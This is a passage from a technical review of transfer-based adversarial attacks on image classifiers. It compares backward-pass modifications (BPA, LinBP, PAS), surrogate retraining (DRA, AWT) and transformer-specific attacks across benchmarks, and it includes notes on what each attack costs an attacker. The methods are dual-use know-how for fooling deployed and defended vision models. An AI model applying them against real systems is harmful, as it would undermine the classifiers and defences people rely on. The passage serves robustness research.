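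At 8/255, the combination's success rate is 16.7 percentage points higher than that of TAIG-R alone, with the same number of gradients, so a changed backward rule can add a lot to an attack that already averages over noisy copies. The opposite held in the 2023 benchmark for LinBP and the augmented attack on the same surrogate. The two tests used different kinds of augmentation and different victims, with no transformers in Huang and Kong's test. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, and I-FGSM results on the same two sets of victims don't show which one does.

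In the benchmark, TAIG was also weaker than a plain attack that averages gradients over scaled and noisy copies, using the same number of gradient computations. This casts doubt on the integrated gradients themselves. VMI-FGSM was likewise weaker than simple averaging over noisy copies. This fits the formula given earlier for VMI-FGSM, in which the correction cancels and leaves only an average.

The averaging attack has a much bigger advantage over LinBP against defended victims. Huang and Kong tested six defences at 16/255, and TAIG-R succeeded on 70.8% of images on average, compared with 45.2% for LinBP. On a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image, TAIG-R succeeded on 56.0% and LinBP on 16.7%.

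### How much depends on LinBP's starting layer

The same paper helps explain why LinBP hardly improved attacks from VGG-19 in the BPA study. Huang and Kong tried all 16 positions from which LinBP could start in that network, at a budget of 16/255 with 100 gradients per image. The average success rate on six victim models ranged from 25.9% to 67.0%, depending on the position.

| Starting position | Average success rate |
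|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 25.9% to 34.9% |
| 9 | 29.2% |
| 10 | 66.0% |
| 11 | 29.7% |
| 12 | 59.1% |
| 13 | 47.0% |
| 14 | 67.0% |
| 15 | 55.1% |
| 16 | 61.5% |

If the positions count convolutional layers from the image upward, starting at 14 changes three ReLUs and starting at 10 changes seven. Those were also LinBP's two best settings in the ConBP experiments, where performance collapsed between seven and nine changed ReLUs, as it does here below position 10. There is no obvious reason for the drop at position 11, where moving the start by one layer in either direction roughly doubles the success rate.

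A poor choice of layer could therefore easily explain LinBP's weak results on VGG-19 in the BPA study. This dependence on layer choice is also a practical weakness, because a real attacker can't test 16 versions on the victim. With 3,000 gradients, the best position reached 75.4%, well short of TAIG-R's 90.3%.

### BPA in the 2026 survey

Wang and colleagues include BPA in their 2026 survey. They run each attack on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255. The model-related attacks in the table below use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the survey's default for this class is ten steps of MI-FGSM. The 13 targets are ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. The defences are an adversarially trained model, HGD, randomised smoothing, NRP and DiffPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model.

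The survey reports one average over all 13 targets. The other averages in the table follow from its scores for individual targets.

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Other convolutional | Transformers | Defences | All 13 | All but ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| SGM | 100.0% | 64.9% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 46.5% | 42.1% |
| LinBP | 100.0% | 72.1% | 30.7% | 33.2% | 46.6% | 42.1% |
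| BPA | 96.2% | 92.1% | 58.0% | 51.9% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| LLTA | 94.9% | 91.8% | 62.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| AWT | 98.6% | 89.5% | 74.5% | 60.5% | 74.4% | 72.4% |
| DRA | 94.3% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 85.8% |

BPA raises MI-FGSM's average success rate by 28 points across all 13 targets, or by 31 points excluding the surrogate, which is the fairer measure of transfer. This is more than three times the gain from SGM or LinBP. The success rate also rises on transformers, such as from 14.5% to 41.4% on ViT, even though the surrogate is convolutional. The largest gain is on HGD, from 17.9% to 76.3%.

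BPA gains least on the adversarially trained model, raising the success rate only from 40.6% to 43.9%. With 1,000 images, a gain that small could partly be chance. The 40.6% starting rate is also misleading, because most of the apparent successes are probably images that the model gets wrong without any perturbation. Plain I-FGSM scores 39.7% on this model, even though it hardly transfers to most of the other targets.

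BPA also fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, less often than MI-FGSM does (96.2% compared with 99.9%). Some loss is unsurprising because BPA uses an incorrect gradient for ResNet-50, although LinBP also uses an incorrect gradient and still fools the model every time.

LinBP and SGM tie in the survey, but LinBP led by more than 23 points in the original LinBP experiments on ResNet-50, which used 300 steps without momentum. SGM was slightly ahead in the 2023 benchmark, which used I-FGSM and its own tuning. LinBP's large original lead therefore doesn't seem to carry over to other set-ups.

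The survey shares its first author with the BPA paper, so the survey team probably ran BPA with good settings. The team may have chosen worse settings for LinBP, which is very sensitive to the starting layer. Even so, three of the model-related attacks that start from ResNet-50 score higher than BPA on average, and DRA leads it by 20 points.

### BPA against attacks that average gradients

The survey's other tables allow a rough comparison of BPA with the base attacks from the BPA study. VMI-FGSM averages 52.7% over the 13 targets, well below BPA, as in the BPA study. SSA averages 68.7%, slightly above BPA, whereas in the BPA study MI-FGSM with BPA beat MI-FGSM with SSA by almost 14 points on ResNet-50.

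The choice of victim models accounts for much of this reversal. BPA still beats SSA on each of the three other convolutional networks, averaging 92.1% to SSA's 86.1%, but SSA leads on the four transformers, 67.8% to 58.0%. A plausible reason is that BPA corrects for details of ReLU and max-pooling that matter mainly to networks of the same family, while SSA's averaging over altered images doesn't depend on the victim's family. The survey's results can't confirm this because they don't separate the two effects.

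The strongest input transformation, OPS, computes gradients under random image operations and random perturbations. It reaches 91.2%, higher than any of the model-related attacks. The scores don't account for differences in computation, because the survey fixes the number of steps and some attacks compute many gradients per step.

Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out combinations of attacks from different classes, so their survey doesn't test whether BPA would still improve OPS or the 2023 benchmark's augmented attack. The closest evidence comes from BPA's own study, where adding it to VMI-FGSM and SSA on ResNet-50 gave a gain of 12 to 13 points. Both are weaker than the best base attacks now available, so BPA could well add less to the best ones.

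### Tuning or retraining the surrogate

The three attacks that rank above BPA in the table do more than replace derivatives. LLTA (Learning to Learn Transferable Attack) is closest to the backward-pass methods. It learns decay factors for the gradient around the skip connections, whereas SGM uses one fixed factor, and it randomly resizes and pads the image. It does no better than BPA on convolutional victim models.

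AWT (Adversarial Weight Tuning) adjusts the surrogate's weights using the adversarial examples it generates. It aims to make the surrogate smoother and to find a perturbation at a flat maximum of the loss, where small changes have little effect. If the loss stays high around the perturbed image, it is more likely to be high on a slightly different network too. AWT does worse than BPA on the three convolutional victims but beats it by 16 points on the transformers.

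DRA (Distribution Relevant Attack) fine-tunes the surrogate before the attack begins. It builds on the idea that images fool many models when they lie where real data are sparse. To the usual classification loss, the fine-tuning adds a penalty on the distance between the gradient of the surrogate's log-probability for a class and the gradient of the log-density of real images in that class, both taken with respect to the image. When the two gradients match, following the surrogate's gradient should move the image away from real examples of its class. DRA scores 70.8% on the adversarially trained model that BPA hardly affects.

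The 2023 benchmark also tested DRA, and its advantage there depends heavily on the set-up. The table gives the accuracy of the nine tuning victims when the surrogate is a ResNet-50. The last column is for RFA, which uses an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Budget | Base attack | Ordinary surrogate | DRA | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | I-FGSM | 87.8% | 48.6% | 47.5% |
| 8/255 | Augmented | 35.7% | 51.1% | 43.0% |
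| 16/255 | I-FGSM | 77.0% | 13.4% | 15.2% |
| 16/255 | Augmented | 15.3% | 14.7% | 9.7% |

With I-FGSM, both retrained surrogates are far better than the ordinary one at either budget, and much better than SGM, LinBP or ConBP. With the augmented attack at 8/255, both are worse than the ordinary surrogate, DRA by 16 points on the 15 additional victims. The survey uses a budget of 16/255 and a fairly simple base attack, which is close to the setting where DRA looks best. DRA's lead over BPA might be smaller at 8/255 with a stronger base attack.

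A robust surrogate may need a larger budget because small perturbations change its output little. Augmentation could also be redundant for a surrogate whose gradients are already smooth. The benchmark does not directly support either explanation, but together they would account for the pattern.

### Robust surrogates against robust victims

Although adversarial training is a defence, it also produces good surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) studied this on a larger scale, applying the same adversarial training to 36 architectures. Four of the smaller ones, three convolutional and one transformer, served as surrogates for attacks on eight larger architectures at a budget of 16/255. Every surrogate and victim had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version.

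Their attack, MIG, combines integrated gradients with momentum. The table gives the average victim accuracy on 2,000 images.

| Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates are better against both kinds of victim, by 6 points against ordinary victims and 35 against adversarially trained ones. Awad and colleagues also contrast the 13.2% with the 32.9% for ordinary surrogates and ordinary victims. That comparison is less fair than comparing surrogates on the same victims, because adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on clean images somewhat.

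In the 2023 benchmark, the contrast was similar for three much more robust victim models at 8/255. With I-FGSM on an ordinary ResNet-50, these models classified 95.6% of the perturbed images correctly. SGM, LinBP and ConBP each lowered this by 0.2 percentage points, while the adversarially trained surrogate lowered it by 3.7. With the augmented attack, accuracy fell to 86.4% using the adversarially trained surrogate but stayed at or above 93.8% using any of the three backward-pass methods.

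BPA's small gain on the survey's adversarially trained model fits this pattern. Adversarial training changes which image features a network relies on, and a new backward rule can't add features that the surrogate never learned.

### What each approach costs

Changing the backward rule takes little setup or computation. BPA, for example, needs no training or training images, and each step adds only a few exponentials at each changed layer. An attacker can apply it to a downloaded model within minutes.

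DRA and adversarial training need a set of training images and enough computing power to train the surrogate, which is an obstacle for some attackers. But the attacker trains the surrogate only once, and each image then takes no more computation than with an ordinary surrogate. In a large attack, the training therefore adds little computation per image, and the attacker can skip it if someone else has already published the weights. Averaging attacks need no training but take more computation per image. TAIG-R computes 1,500 gradients for every image at 8/255, while ten-step MI-FGSM with BPA computes ten.

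The approaches can be combined. A fine-tuned or adversarially trained ResNet-50 still contains the ReLUs and the max-pooling layer that BPA modifies, so an attacker could use BPA on it without further training.

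## Backward-pass changes for other layers and architectures

BPA needs a ReLU or max-pooling layer whose derivative it can change, and many newer networks have neither. Wang and colleagues write in the BPA paper that the method may therefore not apply directly to models such as transformers, and that they hope to extend it by refining the derivatives of other components, such as softmax.

### Networks with little or nothing to replace

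Vision transformers typically use the GELU activation, which multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. GELU is very close to z · s(1.702z), where s is the sigmoid, and the derivative of that expression is BPA's SiLU rule compressed horizontally by a factor of 1.702. A transformer's true gradient therefore already contains almost the same smooth, non-monotonic factor that BPA substitutes for ReLU's derivative, so replacing GELU's derivative with BPA's rule would change little.

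Some convolutional networks have the same problem.

| Network | Activation | Max-pooling | What BPA could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | ReLU | five layers | both |
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | one layer | both |
| Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 | ReLU | none | ReLU only |
| MobileNet v2 | mostly ReLU6 (ReLU capped at 6) | none | activation only |
| EfficientNetV2 | SiLU | none | nothing |
| ConvNeXt | GELU | none | almost nothing |

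BPA's pooling rule, which accounted for most of its lead over LinBP on ResNet-50, does not apply to the wide ResNet or MobileNet v2. In EfficientNetV2, the SiLU rule is the same as the true derivative.

In the 2023 benchmark, plain I-FGSM transferred worse from EfficientNetV2-M than from the other four convolutional surrogates. So adversarial examples made on a surrogate with a smooth activation function don't necessarily transfer well. But the networks differ in many other ways, and EfficientNetV2's weights were trained with SiLU, so this result isn't evidence against using the SiLU derivative on a network trained with ReLU.

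### The softmax inside attention

A vision transformer turns each image patch into a list of numbers called a token. In an attention layer, each token computes a score for every token, and softmax turns these scores into weights. The layer's output is the weighted average of a second set of numbers, the values, which it also computes from the tokens:

output = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ

If s₁ to sₙ are the scores, the derivative of weight aᵢ with respect to its own score is aᵢ(1 − aᵢ), and its derivative with respect to another score sⱼ is −aᵢaⱼ. These derivatives are never exactly zero, but they become tiny when one token takes nearly all the weight. For example, two tokens with scores of 5 and 0 have weights of 0.993 and 0.007, and the derivative of each weight with respect to its own score is 0.0066, compared with 0.25 when the scores are equal.

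A BPA-style change to this derivative would keep the real weights in the forward pass and use a flatter softmax in the backward pass. Halving the scores in the backward pass raises the derivative in the example to 0.035, about five times the true value. It is hard to guess whether this would help an attack. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues list ten attacks designed for transformers and describe none of them as giving softmax a substitute derivative. Several of the ten reduce or remove gradient instead of restoring it.

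### Attacks designed for transformers

Pay No Attention (PNA) removes the gradient through the attention weights altogether. A change in the image affects an attention layer's output in two ways, by changing the values and by changing the weights:

change in output = Σ aᵢ · (change in vᵢ) + Σ vᵢ · (change in aᵢ)

PNA drops the second sum in the backward pass. The forward pass still computes the attention weights from the image, but the backward pass treats them as constants, so the gradient reaches earlier layers only through the values and the skip connections. A plausible reason is that the exact attention pattern is specific to the surrogate. In the survey, PNA is paired with PatchOut, which randomly drops some patches of the perturbation.

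Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) scales the gradient and sets its most extreme entries to zero after attention blocks and MLP blocks (the pairs of fully connected layers that follow attention). Suppose four tokens have gradients of 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 4.0 in some channel. The fourth would dominate the gradient passed to earlier layers, and setting it to zero leaves three values of similar size. This can change the gradient's sign at many pixels, because attention mixes the tokens.

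Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT) scales the gradient differently in each layer to reduce its variance. It also uses a mask based on the image's content to discard some patches, and truncates token gradients to weaken the influence of attention.

Both TGR and ATT deliberately put zeros into the backward pass, which seems to conflict with BPA's claim that truncation harms transfer. But ReLU zeroes the gradients of inactive units, however useful those gradients might be, while TGR zeroes gradients because they are extreme. The results for transformers suggest that transfer depends on which gradients an attack removes, and that the number of zeros is a poor predictor of it.

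Forward Propagation Refinement (FPR) also changes the forward pass. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier refinements of transformer surrogates changed only the backward pass. One part of their method diversifies some of the attention maps, the tables of weights that attention layers produce, and this also shrinks some gradients in the backward pass. The other part accumulates token embeddings from earlier steps to stabilize the forward pass, much as MI-FGSM accumulates gradients. Ren and colleagues report that FPR outperforms the best backward-only refinement by up to 7.0% on average.

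### Results with ViT as the surrogate

The 2026 survey tests these attacks with ViT as the surrogate, using the same 13 targets and budget as its ResNet-50 tests. The last column leaves out ViT itself, on which all four attacks succeed at least 95% of the time.

| Attack | Convolutional | Other transformers | Defences | All 13 | All but ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA with PatchOut | 58.3% | 59.6% | 37.9% | 53.6% | 50.1% |
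| TGR | 68.9% | 68.5% | 44.3% | 61.7% | 58.6% |
| ATT | 70.1% | 75.0% | 45.0% | 63.9% | 60.9% |
| FPR | 73.1% | 64.2% | 44.5% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

FPR does best on convolutional victims, but it trails ATT by almost 11 points on the three other transformers. Its overall score is slightly lower than ATT's, so correcting the forward pass as well has no clear advantage in this test. FPR and TGR differ by less than half a point, which is too small a gap to mean much.

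These figures are not directly comparable with BPA's 66.5% from ResNet-50, because each average includes the attack's own surrogate, and victims related to the surrogate are usually easier to fool. Without ResNet-50 and ViT, the two sets of tests share 11 victims, on which BPA averages 66.1% and ATT 60.8%. BPA does better on the three remaining convolutional networks, with 92.1% against ATT's 73.0%, but ATT does better on the three remaining transformers, with 75.0% against BPA's 63.5%.

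Even this comparison mixes the effect of the attack with that of the surrogate. The survey's table of model-related attacks has no row for unmodified MI-FGSM on ViT, so it doesn't show how much of ATT's score comes from changing the gradient. The highest score with ViT as the surrogate is 75.6%, from LL2S, which changes the surrogate in several ways, such as making its attention sparse and permuting its attention heads.

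### Extending the search to convolutions

*Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAS, a method for convolutional surrogates that changes the backward pass through residual branches, ReLUs and convolutions, and lets an algorithm choose the settings. PAS has no rule for max-pooling.

An ordinary convolution has no skip connection to favour, so PAS creates one by splitting the layer's kernel k, its grid of weights, into two parts:

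k = I + (k − I)

Here I is a kernel with ones at its centre and zeros elsewhere. The two parts add up to the original, so the forward pass is unchanged. In the backward pass, PAS multiplies the second part by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives the backward kernel

I + γ(k − I) = γk + (1 − γ)I

This is the true derivative when γ = 1, and it doesn't use the trained weights when γ = 0. Xu and colleagues compare I to a skip connection, but unlike a normal skip connection, it adds up all the channels at each position, so every input channel receives the same gradient when γ = 0. Trained convolution weights are usually far smaller than 1, so the effect of I can be large even when γ is fairly close to 1.

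For ReLU, PAS uses the identity

ReLU(z) = α · (z + ReLU(−z)) + (1 − α) · ReLU(z)

which holds because z + ReLU(−z) always equals ReLU(z). Differentiating every term just gives back ReLU's ordinary derivative. To change the gradient, the program has to treat ReLU(−z) as a constant in the backward pass. Xu and colleagues spell out such a step for convolutions and residual branches but not for ReLU, so someone reimplementing the method could easily miss it. With that step, the derivative is 1 for positive inputs and α for negative ones.

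This rule lets gradient through inactive units but keeps a jump at zero (unless α is 1), a combination the ConBP experiments didn't test. PAS wasn't tested with the ReLU rule alone. The factor α, calculated from the number of active units and the size of the inputs, roughly approximates LinBP's re-normalisation. Like BPA's temperature coefficient, it depends on the scale of the activations.

PAS chooses its factors by Bayesian optimisation. It tries 2,000 settings, uses each to make single-step adversarial examples from 256 images, and counts how many fool a second model, normally VGG-19. Xu and colleagues report that this search adds about 20 times the computation of a ten-step attack on 1,000 images. Running every trial in full would take 512,000 gradients, about 51 times as many as that attack, so the search presumably stops many trials early. An attacker has to run the search only once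 per surrogate.

The table gives average success rates on 5,000 images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. SVRE attacks ResNet-152 and VGG-19 together, so it has access to the same two models as PAS. IAA (Intrinsic Adversarial Attack) uses softplus in both the forward and backward passes.

| Attack | Five ordinary convolutional victims | ViT-B/16 | Three ensemble-trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|
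| I-FGSM | 28.4% | 5.1% | 9.6% |
| SVRE | 46.7% | 9.9% | 17.6% |
| SGM | 58.1% | 11.7% | 26.7% |
| IAA | 76.6% | – | 36.0% |
| PAS | 84.3% | 50.3% | 52.8% |

PAS has a large lead on the victim models that are hardest to fool. But this is not a controlled comparison, because Xu and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from the original papers, as some settings differ between methods. They also report a higher average of 88.13% for PAS in the text, which probably includes the surrogate itself and VGG-19.

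The PAS paper does not compare PAS with BPA, but both can be compared with LLTA. PAS beat LLTA by 67.0% to 43.8% on the three ensemble-trained victims with ResNet-50 as surrogate, while LLTA and BPA score about the same in the 2026 survey. PAS may well be stronger than BPA on such victims, but I'd put little weight on a comparison that relies on a third method in two different set-ups. Since PAS does not change max-pooling, an attacker could also add BPA's softmax rule to PAS.

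In ablation tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PAS averaged 83.9% over all victims. Searching only the convolution factors gave 65.9%, and searching only the residual factors, as a tuned version of SGM would, gave 48.2%. Randomly sampled factors gave 29.4%, so having more possible changes helps little without a good way to choose among them. The search tended to assign much smaller factors to the final layers, which is consistent with the finding that LinBP and BPA work best when they change late layers.

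When PAS judged settings on the surrogate itself instead of VGG-19, the average fell only to 80.4%. The backward rules that worked best for one large step against ResNet-50 also produced examples that transferred well to other networks, so PAS doesn't depend heavily on having a second model. We would expect this if altered gradients help partly because they approximate the surrogate better over longer distances.

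PAS seems to combine better with input transformations than LinBP. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that LinBP conflicts with random resizing and padding, which agrees with LinBP's poor results under the augmented attack in the 2023 benchmark. With momentum and the same transformation, PAS averaged 62.7% on the ensemble-trained victims from Inception v4, compared with 57.1% for Admix, an attack that mixes in parts of other images. Xu and colleagues claim a consistent improvement of at least 11.5% here, but their table shows Admix ahead on one of the three victims.

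### A case against the SiLU rule

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Propagation rectified attack* that earlier work on substitute derivatives focused only on smoothness. Their conclusion about the shape of the activation derivative conflicts with BPA. They require the derivative to be monotonic and never negative, and the activation's second derivative to have a certain size near zero, so that the backward rule rises noticeably there instead of staying nearly flat.

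Here is how the earlier rules compare.

| Backward rule | Never negative | Monotonic | Slope at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU's true derivative | yes | yes | a jump |
| LinBP | yes | yes (constant) | 0 |
| ConBP, β = 0.5 | yes | yes | 0.125 |
| SiLU rule | no | no | 0.5 |

LinBP fails the third condition, and the SiLU rule fails the first two. ConBP meets the first two and has a gentle slope. If Sun and colleagues are right, the SiLU rule's dip below zero hurts transfer, and the clipped version suggested earlier should do better.

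The attack's backward rule adapts to the features of each layer, unlike BPA, which uses one fixed SiLU curve for every layer. In the forward pass, the attack also adjusts features at several levels of the network, with different decay at different scales.

Sun and colleagues report average gains on ImageNet of 13.85% across ten classical convolutional networks and 15.38% across six other models, and a gain of 5.5% on CIFAR-10. These gains are for the whole attack, so they don't isolate the contribution of the non-negative, monotonic derivative. Like the SiLU rule, GELU's derivative is negative for some inputs and isn't monotonic, so replacing it with a monotonic curve in the backward pass would be a simple way to test the idea on a transformer, where BPA has almost nothing to change.
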